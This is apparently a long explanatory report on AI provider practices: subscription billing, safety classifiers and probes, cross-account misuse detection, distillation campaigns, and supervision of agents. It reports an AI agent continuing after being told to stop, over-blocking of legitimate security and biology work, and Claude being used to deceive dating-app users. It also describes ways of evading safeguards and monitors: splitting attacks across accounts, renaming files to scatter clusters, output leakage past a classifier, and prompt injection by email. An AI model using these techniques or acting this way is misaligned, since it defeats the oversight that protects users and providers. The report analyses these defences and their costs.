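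In May, Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools and automated scripts, worth $20 to $200 at full API prices, according to The Decoder. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that works with Claude, published an explanation for confused users the day after the announcement. Axios reported in *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) that OpenAI used the opportunity to court Anthropic's heavy users. Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due. It wrote in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that third-party apps would still draw on subscription limits "for now".

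Subscribers may still find it hard to tell whether their plan covers their usage or they will be billed separately. In July, the blog post Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduced a warning from another agent tool that Anthropic would bill use of the tool per token, outside the plan. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account*, as it stood in August, reserved the right to charge use of third-party tools to usage credits.

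Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* says that developers building products for others should use API keys, and may not offer Claude login in those products or route requests through users' individual plans. A developer may include an unmodified copy of Claude Code if each user signs in and pays Anthropic or a cloud reseller directly. A start-up therefore can't build a rival coding tool that runs on its customers' $100 Claude plans, although Claude Code runs on those plans.

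Anthropic's capacity argument is plausible, because flat prices depend on most people using less than their full quota, and agents can use all of it. But the weekly quota already limits how much any subscriber can use, whatever the tool. Charging extra for outside tools also favours Anthropic's own. Enforcing the rule reduces users' privacy too, since Anthropic must know which program sent each request, and it prohibits tools that hide their identity.

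Linked billing, a newer option, may suit small developers. TMTPost's *Claude关联计费测试上线* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was testing it. It lets users pay for Claude inside another company's app from their own Claude account, without sharing an API key. Users can see what each app costs and disconnect it. For apps still in testing, they must set a monthly spending limit of $50 or less.

### What a developer can do

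A developer can keep its own count, without storing prompts, by logging the time, request number, model and reported tokens for each call. Comparing the log with the invoice will reveal duplicate charges and calls the developer never made. Separately counting the tokens in the visible text gives a rough check on part of the total. For hidden reasoning, the best available warning is a sudden rise in reported reasoning tokens on similar tasks. The cause might be harder questions or a changed model, but the rise gives the developer something specific to ask the provider about.

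Alerts should go off well before spending reaches its limit, because the product stops working at that point. Anthropic lets API customers set a limit below their tier's cap and smaller limits for individual workspaces, which can keep a runaway program in one workspace from using up the whole budget. The letter company might set a strict limit for its test software and leave more of the budget for the clinics. Automatic top-ups keep a service running but can also pay for a runaway program, so they need a spending limit too.

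A developer can detect changes in the model by running a fixed set of its own tasks every week and comparing accuracy, answer length and reasoning tokens. The tasks should not come from public benchmarks, which a dishonest seller could recognise. Sending them at varied times among normal requests makes them harder to identify. Anyone buying through a reseller should occasionally send the same tasks to the model's maker, with the same settings, and compare the results before concluding that the reseller has swapped the model.

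## Screening requests and answers as they are produced

Screening, unlike billing, requires software to judge what a text means while the user waits. Providers use classifiers for this, which they must first train to distinguish, for example, text about treating an infection from text about spreading one.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Dangerous requests are rare, so a provider that waited to collect enough real examples would train its classifier too late. Anthropic instead starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes an extract from one on chemical weapons, which lists explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications as permitted, and buying or purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden.

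A language model without safety training then writes questions on each topic, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and a model adds disguised versions of the forbidden questions. The researchers train another language model on the results until it can tell harmful text from harmless text. They also add harmless material to the training data, which they collected from outside contractors, not users.

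The permitted entries on the list reduce false positives. A classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to treat any mention of a pathogen as suspicious and flag the clinic's letter about an infected patient. The constitution behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier, protects contexts such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. Its developers also build harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent.

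Such rules can get long. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), the harassment rules alone exceed 300 lines, because each rule settles a borderline case that the others leave open. Anthropic has published a summary of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
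| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block on Fable 5 |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, log analysis | Allow, with some false positives |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things on the prohibited list. Whether a request in the high-risk category is legitimate depends on who is making it and under what authorisation. The verification programmes check both.

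### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

A classifier can score a whole prompt before the model starts to answer. The answer is harder to screen because users see it a few words at a time. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to estimate, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

A classifier that screens an answer as it is produced cannot take back what the user has already seen, so the software around it has to act as soon as the classifier flags something. During testing, an engineering mistake let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have defeated the whole system until the researchers traced the result to this mistake.

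### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the letter about the infected patient scores 0.4 and a disguised request for help with a weapon scores 0.5. A threshold of 0.45 would separate them. But if another clinic's harmless letter scores 0.6, any threshold low enough to stop the disguised request will also stop that letter. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more misuse but also interrupts more legitimate work.

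In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) set thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave false positives on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and most users never ask about hacking. They gave false positives on harmless security questions less than half the weight of missed attacks, so security professionals face more false positives.

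Anthropic has been more willing to interrupt ordinary users of its strongest models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps a "safety margin" by blocking some requests it knows are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier is likely to gain only something harmless. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's tests had found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so users seem to face more false positives for little extra protection.

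According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The company acknowledges that the stricter safeguards can hinder harmless users, and it lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

Better training can reduce false positives without missing more harmful requests. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology constitution in August to spell out harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The clinic should benefit, since Fable 5 can now help with more lab results and clinical tasks, but virologists and toxicologists still get the weaker model.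 Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it didn't publish a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser boundary. Anthropic still uses a safety margin. It kept a wider one for Fable 5.1, whose safeguards trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than those on Opus 5.

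### Constitutional Classifiers++

The 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Some attackers got past it by making an answer look harmless to anyone who had not seen the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with its prompt and can work alone. Paid testers then attacked both systems. The researchers counted a serious breach whenever one technique got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The exchange classifier cut the rate of serious breaches by more than half but needed 50% more computation.

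To reduce computation, the researchers built a cascade in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that requires more computation. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its flags lead only to a second check. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it ran on every exchange.

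The researchers then replaced the first stage with a linear probe. As a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

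A single odd token could still trigger a false alarm, so the researchers smooth the scores. In training they average the raw score, z = w · a + b, over the last 16 tokens:

average score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₆) / 16

Suppose the name of a toxin in the clinic's letter scores +6 and the 15 tokens before it score −4 each. On its own, the name would give a 99.8% probability of harm. The average over all 16 tokens is about −3.4, which gives a probability of about 3%. A harmful answer should keep scoring high for many tokens in a row, so its average should also be high. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, and it needs to store only one number between tokens.

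Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, which lets it score an opening as harmless without a penalty. The same weighting heavily penalises a high score on a harmless exchange, which matters because one flag stops the rest of an answer.

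In the final system, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The two make different mistakes, so together they perform better than either alone. The second check especially helps scientists, because the probe alone flagged more of their harmless requests.

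The researchers compared four systems, including their own version of the earlier design.

| System | Computation, relative to earlier design | Serious breaches per million attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

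The final system needs over 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The new techniques cut refusals by about a third, from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured when they rebuilt the earlier design to 0.05% on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic's comparison makes the drop look larger because it uses the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the earlier design in 2025. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

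Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and achieved one serious breach. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to all the test questions. This is encouraging, but one breach is too few for a precise comparison with the earlier design. At the earlier design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce about 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Bounty programmes can also miss universal jailbreaks. Testers in the programme found none for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

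### Google's probes for Gemini

Cunningham and colleagues tested screening for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are harder to screen for, because requests to attack a system look a lot like requests to defend one. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not test the probes on its answers. Google has since put probes informed by this work into production.

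Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and then tested on very long ones, such as a harmful request attached to a huge amount of harmless code. The simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the few suspicious ones. It missed 99% of the long attacks, compared with 14% of the short ones. A more sophisticated existing design missed 88% of the long attacks.

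The researchers' preferred design averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks. Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely, and one related design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, but the preferred design flagged 1.2%. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

The preferred probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten to disguise them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed fewer (14% and 21%), but it costs far more to run and flagged twice as many harmless security questions. When the probe passed only its uncertain cases to Flash, about 8% of the total, the overall error was lower than for either alone, although the error bars were wide.

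The researchers conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their results also show that a low average rate of false flags can mislead buyers. The preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. At that rate, a security specialist who sent 20 such questions a day would average more than one false flag daily.

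### Predicting how well a probe will work

A provider needs a new probe for every new model, and labelled training examples cost money. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested whether the provider can predict a probe's accuracy before training it. They built six datasets, each with up to a million labelled examples, on subjects such as false statements, jailbreaks and policy violations. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that determine their label. One pair contrasts a request for help printing passable twenty-pound notes with the same request for stage money.

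They trained probes on 20 open models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They defined a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error follows a simple formula:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

*N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *A* and α are constants that depend on the model family and the task. For true and false statements on the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 14%. Larger models also need fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best score, and the largest about 240.

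Wu and Wei fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the error for the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. This result is useful for planning and suggests that probes will improve as models grow. The formula can also guide the choice of probe. On one 32-billion-parameter model, a simple probe that reads only the last token outperformed the all-layer design from Constitutional Classifiers++ when there were fewer than about 9,100 labels, but the all-layer design did better with more.

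The formula fitted least well on policy violations, the task closest to ordinary content moderation, perhaps because the labels were less consistent. Wu and Wei did not test it on live traffic. Half of the examples in their datasets are harmful, whereas a provider may see one harmful exchange among many thousands. They checked the formula at false positive rates as low as 0.1%, but that is still twice the share of all traffic that Anthropic's final system flags. The Gemini study is also a reason for caution, since its simplest probe failed because the prompts were longer, not because the model was too small or the labels too few.

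### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false positives if the misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones. These three figures are illustrative, while the flag rates are the two that Anthropic compares.

| | 0.05% of traffic flagged | 0.38% of traffic flagged |
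|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 4,910 | 37,910 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 0.24% |

At the lower rate, the system flags only 0.05% of traffic, but about 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, only 2% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the system would have to flag 180 exchanges a day instead of 5,000 and still catch the same 90 harmful ones.

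The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common misuse is. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. If harmful exchanges were that common in the example, about 15% of flags would be correct. Requests for serious help with weapons are presumably much rarer, but no one outside the companies can check. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, so even a provider may struggle to measure its own rate of misuse.

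A flag is a reasonable basis for running a second automated check or passing a question to a weaker model. But it is poor evidence that a particular person has done something wrong, which matters when a provider decides whether to suspend an account.

### Is machine reading surveillance?

A provider can screen what people write without storing it. Anthropic describes activations as normally "used, then discarded", and the probe's running average is a single number. A provider could check the receptionist's request, stop the answer if necessary, and keep neither the letter nor the summary. However, providers often keep more than screening needs, as with Fable 5's 30-day retention. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that some independent testers withheld confidential prompts because of this retention.

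Even if the provider stores nothing, software scans every exchange. One can reasonably call this surveillance, because the system examines everyone to find a few people and acts on what it finds. A person who knows that software evaluates each question may not ask about an overdose or a sexual infection, even if the provider deletes the text a second later.

The provider can also change what the software looks for. Developers can adapt a classifier to new threats by editing its constitution, which Sharma and colleagues count as an advantage, but a provider could use the same method to screen for political opinions or competitors' work. Anthropic has come close to screening for competitors' work. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had safeguards against helping to develop frontier language models, and that users could not see when these safeguards applied. Anthropic later apologised and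 said it would make them visible.

The opposing argument is that the provider's computers already have to process every word to produce an answer. A probe adds a calculation, but no person sees the result unless the system raises a flag. Most people accept a spam filter that scans all their email for the same reason. On this view, privacy depends on who learns something about a person, so a score that no one sees or keeps does not reduce it. Stopping misuse immediately may also leave staff with fewer stored conversations to search later.

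The spam-filter comparison is convincing if the provider discards both the text and the score. It is much weaker if the provider attaches the score to an account, because the provider then has a record of suspicion about a person, and in the example above that suspicion would usually be wrong. Anthropic may keep the scores of flagged consumer chats for up to seven years.

Developers can also use people's conversations to build a classifier, even if they keep none when running it. Google's researchers trained and tested their probes partly on user traffic, after removing personal information. In 2025, Anthropic used contractors' material for its classifiers' harmless examples, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers. The failures on long prompts support this suggestion. A provider that wants fewer false positives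 therefore has a reason to keep some of its users' harmless conversations.

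## Finding patterns across conversations and accounts

To recognise misuse that no single exchange reveals, a provider has to compare exchanges over time, and often across accounts that seem unrelated.

### Misuse that looks harmless up close

People misusing a model can avoid notice by splitting the work over several conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect, but a student might ask the same questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to buy goods with military uses through intermediaries. Anthropic calls the individual requests, such as supplier lookups and price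 enquiries, mundane. But the manager also had Claude help write briefings that openly described evading European trade controls, and anyone who read those would have understood the purpose of the other requests.

Attackers can also spread the work over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack to test how well monitors detect it. A supervising model broke hacking exercises into ordinary-looking jobs, such as listing the files in a folder, and gave each job to a separate agent without revealing the purpose. The supervisor solved 37% to 40% of the exercises with help from these more capable agents, and none without it. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of the split-up attacks.

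Stolen API keys also help attackers avoid detection. Anthropic's report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Copying a model through distillation is hard to spot because each answer may be ordinary help with code, and only the quantity is unusual.

### How weak evidence adds up

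Suppose 1 account in 100,000 is malicious, and a certain signal is three times as likely to come from a malicious account as from an innocent one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each independent signal multiplies the odds by three:

odds after n signals = (1 / 99,999) × 3ⁿ

One signal raises the probability that the account is malicious from 0.001% to 0.003%. Ten signals multiply the odds by 59,049 and raise the probability to about 37%.

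For example, a provider might have 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and look for ten signals that each appear on 90% of malicious accounts and 30% of innocent ones. One signal alone would flag 90 malicious accounts and about 3 million innocent ones. Requiring all ten would leave about 35 malicious accounts and 59 innocent ones. People could check a list that short, but most of the customers on it would have done nothing wrong, and the provider would have missed about 65 of the malicious accounts.

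The calculation assumes that the signals are independent. Suppose a clinic specialises in tropical infections, and its letters trigger the same classifier ten times in a week. All ten flags have the same innocent cause, so the later ones add little evidence. The last column below assumes that each signal after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

| Number of signals | Probability if independent | Probability if correlated |
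|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.12% |
| 12 | 84% | 0.26% |

A provider that treated the ten flags as independent would estimate the chance of malice at more than 1 in 3, when it was really about 1 in 870. Combining different kinds of evidence can reduce this error. A payment card shared with a banned account and a sudden change in location are less likely to have the same innocent cause than ten results from one classifier.

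### Linking accounts and clustering conversations

Anthropic compares accounts' IP addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata to find those with a common operator, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A match on any one of these does not prove that the accounts have the same operator. For example, twenty receptionists at one clinic may share an internet connection, and their employer may pay for all their accounts with one card.

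The provider also has to find out whether accounts are doing similar things. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described in December 2024. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, such as "the user wants a medical letter summarised".
2. Another model converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
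3. An algorithm groups conversations whose embeddings are close together.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, for analysts to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider can afford to examine a large share of its traffic this way.

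Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Its models leave private details out of the conversation summaries and later out of the cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations, using an automated auditor to look for details that could identify a person or a small group. The auditor found such details in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

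The researchers also tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, which the researchers attribute partly to poorer test data.

The privacy results apply to research on general use. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and the few staff with access can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic has a good reason, since the minimum size could hide an abuser with only a few accounts, but the people it investigates can take little reassurance from the privacy tests.

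Designated staff review suspicious clusters and can open the conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the reviewers concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had been wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

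Anthropic does not take automatic action based on clusters alone. Clio looks for patterns that many conversations share, so it cannot find a single extreme case.

### What came after Clio

Anthropic has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and, in spring 2026, let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR design their own studies with it. Anthropic (2026) reports that the researchers saw only categories and percentages, never conversations. It acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. If a study turns up a category of prohibited use, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, so research on ordinary use can also lead to enforcement.

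Outsiders have questioned Clio's privacy protections. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted specially written chats in a local copy of Clio. Already knowing a few facts about each invented patient, they got it to reveal medical details from up to 65% of the patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic told them it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. An audit by Imperial College London later failed to identify any user in the data shared with outside researchers, but Annamalai and colleagues object that it did not consider an outsider who can both plant conversations and see Clio's results. Publishing those results makes such an attack easier.

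Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that compares accounts while requests are still arriving, whereas Clio analyses conversations after they happen. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and an embedding, then adds the request to the most similar cluster or starts a new one. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material, or a single request scores high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to block the latest request. The monitor rarely needs this last step, so it adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

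In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor without memory at the same false positive rate. It wrongly refused a request in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a provider with 10 million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 147,000 of them. The improvement in detection is useful, but it shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and misuse is probably much rarer in practice than in the test.

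Six testers also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. It caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers reused variations of them across accounts. The testers found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter an attack over several clusters and delay its detection. Ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory and caused false positives. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several related clusters and removing exact duplicates, but ten differently worded letters from the tropical clinic would still count ten times.

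An earlier study, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), also found that tracking users across conversations helps, but that attackers who split up their tasks can often still evade detection.

### Two investigations

Brown and colleagues describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets around the world. Their software divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, such as mapping a system or checking whether credentials worked. Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. By then, the attackers had begun targeting victims.

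In April 2026, Anthropic examined two weeks of activity by a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. It found that Claude was using over 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people who had been told that the service was fully human. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the payment scheme was visible in any one exchange. Anthropic banned the accounts, most of which belonged to proxy networks that resell access to Claude. Anthropic often shuts down such networks by looking for signs of account abuse, which it can do without understanding the conversations.

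Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable. They show that cross-account detection can work, but not how much misuse it misses or how many innocent accounts investigators examine.

### Catching companies that copy a model

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic had noticed tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts, all aimed at narrow abilities such as coding. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of these accounts to individual researchers.

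Repetition alone would be poor evidence of misuse, because the letter tool also sends nearly identical instructions thousands of times a day from many clinics. To avoid banning honest developers, a provider needs to combine repetition with evidence about who controls the accounts.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. By then, the campaign had collected over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

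A larger campaign followed between May and July, with 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba and a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Detection made copying Claude harder but did not stop it.

Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to prevent copying. It argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that copying reasoning can transfer dangerous abilities even if those abilities barely come up in the exchanges. Copying also lets a competitor match an expensive product cheaply. Because these motives do not conflict here, customers cannot tell from the safety argument how far commercial interests influence what Anthropic looks for.

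TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had publicly responded to the February accusations by the time it published. Just Security reported that OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee, which makes Anthropic's account more credible. Outsiders still cannot examine most of the evidence, because it is in the providers' logs.

The investigations also exposed people who did not know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. Anthropic's report describes one such customer, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who had revealed internal code and working passwords. Moonshot caused this exposure, but Anthropic's records let its investigators study someone who had never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

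### Could a provider do this without keeping the text?

Anthropic says its 30-day retention rule is essential for detecting coordinated attacks. Channel Insider quotes a risk report in which the company conceded that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ...". A provider could intrude less by deleting the text and keeping only metadata and derived signals, such as risk scores, short summaries and embeddings. How well this would work depends on the type of misuse.

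| Misuse | What signals and metadata could show | What the provider would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model | Linked accounts, high volume, repeated prompt patterns | Details of how the copying works |
| Stolen key | Unusual volume, timing or location | What the thief did and whom to warn |
| Coordinated accounts | Shared payments and similar summaries | Proof that the shared purpose breaks the rules |
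| Work split over sessions | A series of slightly suspicious topics | How the pieces fit together |

Work split across sessions is the hardest to detect from signals alone. *Magnet* (2026) found that reducing a user's activity to a single measure is a poor way to detect it, because attackers can add enough irrelevant material to hide the important evidence. The paper recommends tracking what a user has gradually enabled the model to produce. A provider could in principle keep such a record after deleting the conversations. But the record would have to be detailed to be useful, and a detailed summary of the clinic's letter could reveal the patient's illness almost as clearly as the letter itself.

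Deleting the text also prevents a provider from searching past conversations for a form of attack it learns about later. A score reflects only what the classifier could detect when it ran, and the provider cannot recalculate it without the text. An honest customer may also struggle to challenge a flag if nobody has kept the exchange that caused it.

Anthropic offers a case in support of retention. In May 2026, its biology classifier blocked a grant application for research into making a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the application to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. The platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts outside that service. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude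 through zero-retention partners. Retention would have made these users easier to investigate, although the first warning came from a classifier that does not need stored text.

The cases also suggest roughly how long a provider needs to keep records. One criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks, which a 30-day record would cover. Alibaba's campaign lasted longer, but a provider could track a similar campaign mainly through metadata, which it can keep after deleting the text.

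The case for keeping text is strongest when work is done slowly and split across conversations, because software then has to read several conversations together. Software can do this without the provider's staff having access to the text. Under Private Safety Processing, for example, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

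## Supervising agents that act for users

Screening and cross-account analysis are mostly used to find customers who misuse a model. Agents send email, run code or buy things for users, and they can cause harm even when the customer is honest and no text looks suspicious. For example, an agent could write "Your refund is on its way" after paying the wrong person.

### Judging actions

Whether an agent's action is right depends on what the user asked for, whereas a classifier can often judge a sentence by its subject. For example, deleting a folder is helpful if the user wanted it gone, but not if she wanted a copy. A monitor therefore needs access to the user's instructions, the proposed action and a record of what the agent has done so far. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists mistakes and unauthorised actions among the problems that monitoring can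 detect. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after the user has told it to stop, which a monitor can detect only by comparing several steps.

The monitor may also have to read other people's messages. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns of prompt injection, in which an agent reads untrusted text designed to override its instructions. For example, someone could email the clinic with instructions for its agent to forward the patient list. To catch this, the monitor would have to examine incoming mail.

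False alarms also add up over a long task. If a check wrongly stops a share *f* of legitimate actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a task with *n* checked actions is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a check wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions and each task takes 50 actions, it would interrupt about 39% of legitimate tasks. Making the check ten times more accurate would reduce that to about 5%, and so would checking only the five most consequential actions in each task. The second option is easier, so it makes sense to let an agent search and draft freely but check it before it sends a message or makes a payment. However, this would miss harm an agent can do by reading something, such as a private file it did not need.

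### How OpenAI supervises dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents in ChatGPT that keep working towards a user's goals between conversations. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user recently bought. It checks the shop's price-match policy by itself, but requests a refund only once the user approves.

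OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes several layers of protection. Each dot has its own computer, which should keep its mistakes away from files on the user's laptop, though not from the accounts she has connected. She can write Custom Rules about what it may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. The separation helps because a model that has misread an email may also misjudge its own reply. The user can follow the work as it happens and, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, review it, redirect it or pause the dot at any time.

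| Control | Who holds it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting apps | User | Connecting a mailbox exposes everyone who writes to it |
| Custom Rules | User | They cover only situations the user thought of |
| Reviewing work and pausing the dot | User | The dot may act while nobody is watching |
| Allowing dots at work | Employer's administrator | An administrator who does nothing may leave them on |
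| Separate workspace | OpenAI | It cannot contain an email after the dot sends it |
| Check before an action | OpenAI | The user has to trust OpenAI's judgement of risk |

The user's rules and OpenAI's check complement each other because OpenAI cannot know that a user's biggest client hates automated replies, and few users would think to write a rule about every kind of fraud.

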